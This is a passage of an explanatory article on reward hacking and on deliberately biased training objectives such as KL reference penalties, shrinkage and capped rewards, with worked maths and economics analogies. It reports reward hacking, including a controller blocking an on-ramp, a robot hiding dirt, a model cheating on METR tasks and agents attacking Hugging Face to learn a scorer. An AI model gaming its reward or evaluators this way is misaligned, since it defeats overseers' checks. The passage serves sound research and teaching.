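# Deliberately biasing a training objective away from the true goal to limit reward hacking

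## What does it mean to train on an objective other than the one you want?

In reinforcement learning, a designer trains an AI system by giving its behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the system's policy so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The policy is the system's rule for choosing actions or responses, written as a probability for each one in each situation. This works well if the reward measures what the designer wants, but often no such measure exists. For example, there is no direct way to measure whether advice is honest or whether a city's traffic runs well. The designer therefore trains on a substitute that a machine can compute, called the proxy reward. What the designer actually wants, written as if it were also a reward function, is called the true reward or true goal.

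Strong training on a proxy for the goal tends to produce reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well but that the designer would never have accepted. The natural remedy is a better proxy, but the designer can also train on an objective they know to be a worse statement of the goal. In the most common version, the designer subtracts points when the trained policy behaves differently from a trusted reference policy, usually an earlier model or a model of how people behave, even though resembling the reference is not part of the goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting language models to people's preferences, includes such a penalty in its standard form, as Wang, Tian and colleagues describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

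### A traffic controller that blocks the on-ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained driving policies in a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Most of the simulated cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The trained policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars, based on the positions and speeds of those cars and the cars just ahead and behind. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy reward is average speed.

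Rewarding average speed in place of the true goal was harmless with small neural networks, which learned to merge the car onto the highway, slowing the traffic there a little. Larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp. Cars on the highway greatly outnumber cars on the ramp, so average speed rises when nobody merges, but the people on the ramp never get to work. The switch came abruptly as the networks grew, so a designer who had tested only small ones would have had little warning.

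Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured how much training on a proxy can hurt the true reward. They defined the true reward as minus the total commute time of all vehicles, so scores nearer zero are better. A policy that imitates human drivers scored −2.28 thousand, while one trained only on average speed scored −57.38 thousand, about twenty-five times as bad. Training directly on commute time, which a real designer could not do, reached −0.93 thousand, so it was possible to do much better than human drivers.

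Language models are also trained on proxies. Wang and colleagues describe a learned reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, an AI judge used in place of people, and an automatic check of the answer, such as a test suite or a maths checker. Training on automatic checks is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A test suite covers only the final result, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation can pass it, even though the suite looks hard to fool.

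Current models already show this problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. It estimated that the length of task the model could complete half the time was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but it considers neither figure robust. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described how about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

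### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a strict definition. Write J for the reward that a policy collects on average over a run. A proxy is hackable, relative to a true reward and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This condition holds even if no training run would ever make that change.

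"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen every day to cleaning only the attic on half of all days, and nothing on the rest, then raises the proxy from 0 to ½ and lowers the true reward from 1 to ½.

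Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, an unhackable proxy must rank every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. The argument is simplest for policies that choose at random between other policies at the outset and then stick with the choice. Mixing a policy that is best on both rewards with one that is worst on both, in different proportions, produces a scale from worst to best. Any other policy has two places on this scale, one at the mixture that matches its true reward and one at the mixture that matches its proxy reward. If the two places differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the proxy is hackable. For an unhackable proxy, the two places must therefore coincide for every policy, which means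 the two rewards rank policies the same way. The same result holds when only policies that already score close to the maximum are considered.

Practically every proxy in use is hackable on this definition, because practically none ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies it misjudges are ones with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which training on the proxy would hardly ever produce. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Training on a hackable proxy may also finish without any hacking.

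Laidlaw and colleagues start instead from the way designers pick proxies. A traffic engineer thinks of average speed because, among the drivers she has watched, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. So they require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under some base policy, which is the reference policy by another name:

r = average over the base policy's behaviour of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true reward − its mean) / its standard deviation], with r > 0.

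Hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy: J_true(π) < J_true(base). The correlation requirement excludes cases such as training on the true reward with its sign flipped, which nobody would call a proxy. The base policy is the threshold because a designer whose trained policy does worse would have been better off skipping the training and using the base policy. The ramp-blocking controller meets the definition, with a true reward of −57.38 thousand against the base policy's −2.28 thousand.

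This definition depends on whose behaviour serves as the base. On the same merging task, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward across runs of their own controllers, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found a clearly positive one under human-like driving. The measurements also differ in other ways, such as Pan's using whole runs and Laidlaw's using single moments, but they suggest that the correlation depends on the behaviour as well as the proxy. The threshold is also limited, because a controller at −2.2 thousand would not count as hacking even though −0.93 thousand was attainable.

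### Errors, departures and harmless additions

The engineer who chose average speed made a mistake. Had someone pointed out the on-ramp to her beforehand, she would have changed the reward. An error of this kind is a gap between the true goal and the designer's best statement of it. A deliberate departure is a further gap, between that best statement and the objective that she actually trains on, and she opens it knowingly. Suppose she still cannot measure commute time, keeps average speed, and trains on

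average speed − β × (difference from human driving),

where β, the penalty strength, sets how much the difference counts. She has no wish for human-like driving as such. If the controller found some inhuman manoeuvre that got everybody home sooner, she would be delighted, and the penalty would count against it all the same. What she gets in exchange is that standing on a ramp for ever, which human drivers hardly ever do, becomes expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty of this sort puts a floor under the true reward, and in their traffic experiments the best version did better than human-like driving. An error calls for correction as soon as somebody finds it. A departure can stay in place after everyone knows about it, since taking it out may bring the hack back.

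Some additions to a reward are neither errors nor departures. Designers often add hints to help a learner that would otherwise wander about for a long time before it earned anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the hints that leave the best policy unchanged. Give every situation s a number φ(s), its potential, for example minus the distance to the goal. For each step from s to the next situation s′, add

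F = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run these additions cancel, because the potential of each situation along the way enters once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the potential of the starting situation remains, and the policy has no influence on that. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best one stays best.

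Other kinds of hints can go wrong. One learner, given a bonus for progress towards a goal while learning to ride a bicycle, rode in a loop and collected the bonus on every lap. Using a potential, a technique called potential-based shaping, prevents this because the learner loses as much reward riding away from the goal as it gains riding back. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based hints have the same effect as a different initial guess about the value of each action. Potential-based shaping therefore speeds up learning but doesn't protect against hacking. If blocking the ramp is the best policy for average speed, it is still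 the best policy after shaping.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) compares shaping and a penalty in a small experiment. A robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor reads both as clean. With the sensor's reading and a shaping term as its reward, the robot scored 23 on the proxy and delivered no dirt. Osei then subtracted 2 points for each piece that the robot hid or was still carrying at the end. The proxy score was again 23, but the robot delivered two of the four pieces. The improvement was not due to the penalty alone, because this robot also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, performance fell back after the demonstrations were removed midway through training.

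In this grid, the total change in the proxy over an episode equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number that the robot hid or was still carrying at the end. A penalty of 1 would therefore have corrected the proxy, making its total equal to the true reward's. A penalty of 2 makes hiding dirt score worse than leaving it on the floor, although both earn the same true reward, so the extra point deliberately biases the training objective away from the true one.

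### Forms of departure

This sort of exaggeration is one of several ways to bias a training objective. The table illustrates them with traffic examples, except in the last row, which needs a system that takes instructions.

| Form | What the designer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise difference from a reference | Subtracts a term that grows as the policy moves away from trusted behaviour | Charge the controller for driving unlike people |
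| Discount doubtful reward | Lowers the proxy where its estimate is uncertain | Give less credit for speed in unfamiliar traffic |
| Cap the reward | Gives no credit beyond a set level | Ignore average speed above the normal flow |
| Shorten the horizon | Ignores rewards that arrive later | Count speed over the next few seconds only |
| Exaggerate or omit parts of the goal | Weights a part more than it matters, or leaves it out | Count waiting time on the ramp twice |
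| Change the instruction given in training | Words the task differently in training and in use | Tell a language model in training that it may exploit the tests |

### Two measures of difference

A penalty for differing from a reference needs a measure of difference, and two recur in the literature. Let ρ(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives response y, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy gives it. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/ρ(y), averaged over the responses that the trained policy gives:

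KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/ρ(y)).

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, less one:

χ²(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) · (π(y)/ρ(y) − 1).

Both are zero when the two policies are identical.

Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a question, a sensible answer and a piece of nonsense that the proxy happens to score highly. The reference policy gives the nonsense once in 100 times, and the trained model gives it half the time. The ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's is 50 for the nonsense and about 0.505 for the sensible answer. The KL divergence is therefore ½ ln 50 + ½ ln 0.505, or about 1.6, and the chi-squared divergence is ½ × 49 − ½ × 0.495, or about 24. If the reference gave the nonsense only once in 1,000 times and the trained model still gave it half the time, the KL divergence would rise by a little over 1, to about 2.8, while the chi-squared divergence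 would rise about tenfold, to about 249.

The KL and chi-squared divergences differ much less for modest shifts. If the reference gives two responses equally often and training moves the split to 60/40, the divergences are 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. Dropping one of two equally common responses also produces fairly small divergences, 0.69 and 1. Both divergences become large, especially chi-squared, when the trained model often gives responses that the reference rarely gives.

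For a controller that acts over time, the same formulas can be applied to the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there over a whole run. A car driven in a human-like way almost never stands on the ramp indefinitely, while a car under the ramp-blocking controller does little else, so the ratio for that situation is very large. If the reference policy never does something, both divergences become infinite as soon as the trained policy does it, so the penalty rules out useful new manoeuvres as well as hacks.

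## Why can a deliberately biased objective serve the true goal better?

The traffic engineer's penalty for driving unlike people discourages some good manoeuvres as well as bad ones, so it must bring a gain that outweighs that loss. If she can only measure her goal badly, the penalty can help by reducing two problems. First, training favours policies with high measured scores, and a high score is often partly measurement error. Second, training shifts behaviour towards whatever the proxy measures, at the expense of whatever it leaves out. Both problems are familiar from decisions about projects, employees and borrowers that have little to do with AI.

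### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects and funds the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is the project's true value plus an error, and the errors average zero. The chosen project will still be worth less than its estimate on average, because a project is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive. This effect is now called the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which proposed a remedy for it.

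If three projects are worth the same and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the project with the highest estimate falls short of it by 0.85 on average. With 30 projects, the shortfall is around 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The curse weakens if one project is much better than the rest. When the three true values are one unit apart, the company picks the best project 73% of the time, and its choice falls short by 0.54 on average. When they are three units apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of an error in their simulation. Training an AI system is closer to the case of many equal projects, since it searches through a vast number of policies, many of which differ only slightly in true value.

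Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew beforehand about projects of that kind. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, with variances V and E, then

expected true value = prior average + V/(V + E) × (score − prior average).

The fraction V/(V + E) pulls each score back towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The noisier the measurement, the stronger the pull.

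For example, suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. Option A scores 3 on a measurement with error variance 4, and option B scores 2 on one with error variance 0.25. The fraction is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for A and 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for B, so their expected true values are 0.6 and 1.6. Choosing by score would select A, even though B's expected true value is higher by 1.

This reversal happens only because the two measurements differ in reliability. If every score had the same error variance, all of them would shrink by the same fraction and A would stay ahead, so the company would expect less from A but still fund it. A useful bias must therefore be uneven. Cutting the reward for average speed by a tenth everywhere would leave the ramp-blocking controller with the same relative lead over its rivals. A penalty for unusual driving is largest where the engineer has least reason to trust average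 speed, because she has only seen high average speed accompany short commutes when people drive normally.

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label that reads 50. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. With nine noisy labels, at least one was likely to be above 50.

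Shrinkage also seems to work outside examples like this. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their version reduced bias more than existing methods did, in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta Platforms.

Whether shrinkage counts as a deliberate departure from the true goal depends on how the designer does it. A shrunken score is biased in one sense, because it understates the value of a truly excellent option on average. But if the designer could compute it exactly, it would also be her best estimate of the goal given the original score. She usually can't, because she would need to know how good policies tend to be (the prior) and how large the errors are for behaviour nobody has seen yet. Several commenters on the same post worried about where the prior would come from. A penalty for distance from a reference policy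 is a crude substitute for the calculation, and the designer knows it is wrong in places.

### Errors with heavy tails

When true values and measurement errors are normally distributed, selecting more strongly for high scores still helps. Among equally reliable measurements, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, though the increase is smaller than the scores suggest. This can fail if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so.

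To see why, suppose one option is truly worth 1 and another is worth 0, and divide the better option's chance of scoring above some threshold by the worse option's chance.

| Distribution of errors | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of an error above x falling as x^(−2.5) | 5.7 | 1.3 |

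With normal errors, a score of 10 is so improbable that even a little true value makes an option far more likely to reach it. But if the errors follow a power law, an option that scores above 10 almost certainly has a huge error, and an option worth nothing is nearly as likely to have one as an option worth 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove several theorems about this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the measure as the goal plus an independent error, and ask what happens to the goal among options whose measured score is in the top 1%, the top 0.1% and so on. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal in this top group falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors are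 exponential, the average goal value rises as selection tightens, then levels off. If the errors follow a power law instead, the average rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been without selection.

In that last case, an option with a very high score can have a lower expected true value than one with a lower score. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors are at least 0.05 and follow the power law in the table. An option that scores 1.05 then has an expected true value of about 0.97, while one that scores 10 has an expected true value of about 0.53. Shrinking every score by a fixed fraction would not help, because it keeps the same ranking, which needs to be reversed at the top. The designer would do better to give no credit beyond a certain score, or to stop optimising early.

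El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough but strict limit on how selective one should be when errors follow a power law. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, one shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These limits apply when the errors have heavy tails. If the goal has the heavier tail, an extreme score is usually a sign of real value, and the measure remains excellent.

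They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the algorithm has already shown. The measure used for testing underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, which most people would consider good. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the true goal, but the candidate with the highest measured score scored only 986 on it. This is a single toy simulation, but the measure's errors were not independent of the goal, and the damage was far greater than a return to the average would cause.

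For reward hacking in general, it is doubtful that the error is independent of the true goal, because hacks tend to be cases where a large error accompanies a bad outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such a link can make the expected value of the true goal fall without limit as selection gets stronger, even if the errors have mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. It is enough for the errors to have the heaviest tails among the worst options.

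Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two forms of dependence between the goal and the error. They call Goodhart's law benign if the measure becomes uninformative at its highest values but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal levels off below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. Normally distributed goals and errors produce the benign form even if they are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error. The second case, in which errors had a power-law tail and large errors went with low values of the goal, produced the strong form, and the goal fell faster when the tail was lighter. To decide how much to distrust a high score, a designer therefore needs to know both the shape of the error's tail and what behaviour the large errors come with. Majka and El-Mhamdi also cite a proof that, with heavy-tailed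 rewards, a KL penalty can still allow policies with an enormous proxy reward and a low true one.

### Rewarding one part of a job

So far, the problem has been that a designer picks the wrong option from a list, but rewards can also change what is on the list. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) traces this idea to two economics papers. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Baker showed in 1992 that pay based on an imperfect performance measure systematically distorts what people do.

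A simple version of such a model has a contractor who writes software for a client. Let a be the effort that goes into passing the client's tests and b the effort that goes into making the code easy to maintain, which no test checks. The client pays w for each unit of a. The contractor also takes some pride in tidy code, worth m to him per unit of b. He chooses a and b to maximise

w·a + m·b − a²/2 − b²/2 − k·a·b.

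The squared terms mean that each task gets more tiring the more of it he does. The last term, with k between 0 and 1, means that work on one task makes the other more tiring. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

a = (w − k·m)/(1 − k²) and b = (m − k·w)/(1 − k²).

Raising w therefore increases a and reduces b. The surplus from the project is p·a + q·b minus the same effort costs, where p and q are what the two kinds of work are worth to the client. The costs count because she has to compensate him for them.

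One might expect the client to pay exactly what testable work is worth, so w = p. But a slightly higher w changes the surplus by (p − w)/(1 − k²) through the extra testable work and by −k(q − m)/(1 − k²) through the lost maintenance. Those two effects cancel at

w = p − k(q − m).

With p = q = 1 and m = k = 0.5, the best payment is 0.75. At the honest payment of 1, the contractor sets a = 1 and b = 0, and the surplus is 0.500. At 0.75, he sets a = 0.67 and b = 0.17, and the surplus is 0.542. If the client could also measure maintenance and reward it properly, a and b would both be 0.67 and the surplus would be 0.667. Underpaying for testable work recovers a quarter of the surplus she loses because she can't measure maintenance.

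The client in this example knows exactly what testable work is worth and still rewards it at a different rate. Better information about p would not change that, whereas in selection the bias came from uncertainty about the scores. The size of the bias also matters, since a payment of 0.5 gives a surplus of 0.500, the same as the honest payment, and a payment of 0.25 gives only 0.375.

By the same formula, the client should not bias the payment if k = 0, because the two tasks don't compete, or if m = q, because the contractor's own pride already makes him value maintenance as much as the client does. If k is negative, so that working on one task makes the other easier, the client should bias the payment upward, above p. In the example with k = −0.5, the best payment is 1.25.

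### Underusing data that people can manipulate

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, found a similar result for people who are being judged. Take a lender who sets credit limits from a credit score, knowing that borrowers can improve their scores by opening and closing accounts. Each borrower has a natural score η, which is what the lender wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. If the lender puts weight c on the observed score x, a simple version of their model gives

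x = η + c·γ.

The more the score counts, the more borrowers game it. Some are better at this than others, so the lender can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same amount from everybody. A borrower with a high score might be reliable or just good at gaming it.

The lender wants each limit to match η, and her loss is the average squared difference between the two. Part of this loss comes from the blurring, and the rest comes from using the blurred score in a way the data don't support. In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, η and γ are uncorrelated and both have variance 1. Their formula then gives the following losses.

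| Lender's rule | Weight | Loss from blurring | Loss from misusing the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expects no gaming | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Re-estimates the weight until it settles | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Commits to underusing the score | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

A lender who doesn't foresee gaming does no better than one who ignores the score. If she keeps re-estimating the weight from new data, it settles at 0.68, which is the best fit to the behaviour it causes but is still too high. Because the fit is already at its best there, a slightly lower weight barely worsens her predictions for a given amount of gaming, while it immediately reduces gaming. Frankel and Kartik prove that whenever the settled weight is positive, the best weight is lower.

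A deliberately biased weight is hard to stick to. Once borrowers have responded to a weight of 0.59, a fresh analysis of their data gives about 0.74, and a lender who switches to that weight brings the gaming back. A bank in a competitive market may have to switch anyway, since rivals that use the data fully will have an advantage. A developer who repeatedly refits a reward model to the latest outputs and then trains on it again could drift away from a biased objective in the same way.

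The lender cuts the weight to change what borrowers do. Frankel and Kartik point out that their argument doesn't depend on noisy estimates, the usual reason for shrinking a coefficient. Borrowers weigh the benefit of a higher score against the trouble of getting one, so a smaller benefit means less gaming. That is why a uniform cut works here, although it changed nothing for the company choosing between equally noisy projects.

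The result depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. A college, for example, might value the ability to prepare for a test because that ability helps in later courses. If the college values it enough, the result reverses. The best weight can also exceed 1 if gaming is mild and the weakest applicants do most of it, because gaming then narrows the gaps between scores and the decision-maker has to widen them again.

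### From employees to trained models

A trained model earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so it isn't obvious that any of this applies to one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) discuss the difference in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Human agents have their own interests, so a contract has to give them a reason to serve someone else's, while an AI system's goal is in principle whatever its designer sets.

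They argue that the comparison still holds because nobody can write a complete reward function, for much the same reasons that nobody can write a complete contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. When a system is trained on a reward that differs from what the designer values, its behaviour follows the reward, which creates a conflict of interest that didn't exist before training.

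Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe how the parties to a contract may deliberately leave out a term they could have written, because enforcing it would encourage bad behaviour on some matter that they can't put in the contract. Similarly, in machine learning, Ajakan and colleagues found in 2015 that a classifier coped better with a new kind of data if training hid from it which kind each example belonged to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider this a strategic choice by the designer to prevent a distortion that the learning algorithm would otherwise introduce.

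Wang and Huang apply the multi-task model to AI directly. The evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter in the system's output. A fixed budget, such as the computation available for an answer, replaces tiredness, and the system divides it among all the qualities that matter. A weight on each quality replaces the wage. This weight combines the evaluation's reward with the designer's true valuation, which the system is assumed to have absorbed. They claim only that a model behaves as if it maximised such a weighted sum, not that it literally does. Given these assumptions, they prove that qualities outside the evaluation never receive more effort than they should, and normally receive less.

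Suppose accuracy and clarity are equally valuable in an answer, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation checks only accuracy. If the reward and the absorbed goal count equally, the effective weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity. The best split of effort under these weights is proportional to their squares, so accuracy gets 80% and clarity 20%. Total quality is 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

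Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight a distortion index. In this example, it is 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity. They propose computing it before deployment to predict which qualities will suffer. For example, if raters can't tell uncomfortable truths from pleasing errors, the reward will give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index predicts flattery. They expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs to check, and 100 tools make 4,950. They suggest experiments to test these predictions but don't report any.

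Unlike the economists' model, though, a fixed budget leaves out the effect of payment on total effort. A contractor who isn't paid will mostly stop working, which is why the client's best payment was 0.75 and not close to zero. In the example above, the best reward for accuracy would be almost zero, because shrinking it makes the split more even and the language model spends its whole budget anyway. The example also assumes that the language model has already absorbed the true goal, but doesn't explain what training produced those good habits.

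The reference penalty resembles the cost of effort more closely. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference, much as the contractor's tiredness grows with work. The reference policy's existing habits play the same role as the contractor's pride in tidy code. The penalty also makes the size of the reward matter in AI training. Halving the reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the reward is the whole objective, but if a reference penalty is subtracted from it, halving the reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty strength.

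Unlike the client, who has to cover the real cost of the contractor's tiredness, a designer loses nothing merely because her model differs from the reference. If effort costs are left out of the surplus, p·a + q·b changes with w at the rate (p − k·q)/(1 − k²). This rate is positive in the earlier example, so a higher reward for the measured part is always better, and 0.75 is no longer the best value. Underweighting the measured part helps only if the unmeasured part that training displaces is worth more than the measured part it adds, or becomes worth more as it gets scarcer. This is true of the traffic controller, because getting the last cars off the ramp matters much more than a little extra speed on the highway.

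In these examples, the bias is unnecessary if the designer can measure the true goal perfectly. With no measurement error, the shrinkage fraction is 1 and the scores don't change. If the client can also reward maintenance, and pays enough that the payment and the contractor's pride together equal its full value, the contractor's choices maximise the surplus and changing the payments can only reduce it. A lender whose borrowers can't alter their scores should put full weight on them. More generally, if training always finds the best policy for the objective it is given, no objective can lead to a better policy than the true goal. Real training doesn't always find the best policy, so changing the objective can sometimes help even a designer who knows the true goal exactly.

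## How does a penalty for departing from reference behaviour work?

For a language model answering a given prompt, let r(y) be the proxy reward of response y, with ρ and π again standing for the reference policy and the trained policy. Training with a reference penalty then tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖ρ).

The first term is the expected proxy reward, and β sets how much the objective subtracts for each unit of KL divergence. The best policy always gives the response with the highest proxy reward if β is zero, and is almost identical to the reference if β is very large.

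### The policy that the objective favours

For any β above zero, a formula gives the best policy directly:

π*(y) = ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

In words, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

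r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β·ln Z.

Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is largest when π = π*.

The formula is easiest to interpret as a rule about odds. For any two responses a and b,

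π*(a)/π*(b) = ρ(a)/ρ(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference. A hack that is rare under the reference needs extra proxy reward to make up for its rarity, but the amount needed grows slowly as the hack gets rarer. A hack ten times rarer than another needs only β·ln 10, or about 2.3β, more proxy reward to end up equally common. With a chi-squared penalty, a rare hack needs much more extra reward.

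### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, one of which is a hack that the proxy badly overrates.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Better answer | 0.299 | 2 | 2 |
| Hack | 0.001 | 10 | −5 |

On the reference policy's responses, this proxy is right 99.9% of the time and has a correlation of about 0.58 with the true reward, so a designer who tested it there would probably be satisfied. The formula gives the following policies.

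| Policy | Ordinary answer | Better answer | Hack | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| β = 6 | 66.2% | 33.4% | 0.4% | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| β = 2 | 54.6% | 38.4% | 7.0% | 2.02 | 0.96 |
| β = 1 | 7.3% | 8.5% | 84.3% | 8.67 | −3.97 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | −5 |

At β = 1, the hack's reference probability of 0.001 is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which easily outweighs its rarity. At β = 6, the multiplier is only 5.3. At β = 2, the model gives the hack only 7% of the time and the better answer more often than before. But its expected true reward is still below the reference policy's, so this counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

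The penalty that stops the hack also prevents most of the possible improvement. Always giving the better answer would earn 2, or 0.71 more than the reference, but the policy at β = 6 earns only about 0.02 more. No other value of β does noticeably better. The hack leads the ordinary answer by 9 points of proxy reward and the better answer leads it by only 1, but the same β applies to both. At β = 6, the odds of the better answer against the ordinary one rise by a factor of just 1.18.

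A different reference policy would help more than a different β. If the reference produced the hack one time in a million, the policy at β = 1 would produce it about 0.5% of the time and earn an expected true reward of 1.50.

### Where the penalty came from

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used this penalty to improve a neural network that had learned to write melodies from data. They trained a copy of the network to follow rules of music theory while staying close to the original. They argued that designers often can't fully trust a hand-written reward, but that the data alone may not be enough either. They took the mathematics from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller is penalised for deviating from a default policy. They also tried a simpler version that added only ln ρ(y) to the reward. The best policy under that version makes a single choice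 at each step, because the objective doesn't reward spreading probability across several options.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined the penalty with a reward model trained on people's choices between texts. They wanted the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was valid. In tasks where people judged only whether a text was cheerful or vividly descriptive, the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In those tasks the penalty partly expressed the goal itself, since the researchers wanted coherent text.

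Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same penalty to train models that summarise Reddit posts. They intended it to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

### How language-model training applies the penalty

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of π(y)/ρ(y) is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. Suppose the trained model is 2, ½ and 8 times as likely as the reference to write the tokens of a three-token response. The log-ratios are 0.69, −0.69 and 2.08, which add up to 2.08. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.21 from the response's reward. If the trained model is less likely than the reference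 to write a response, the total is negative and the response gets a bonus.

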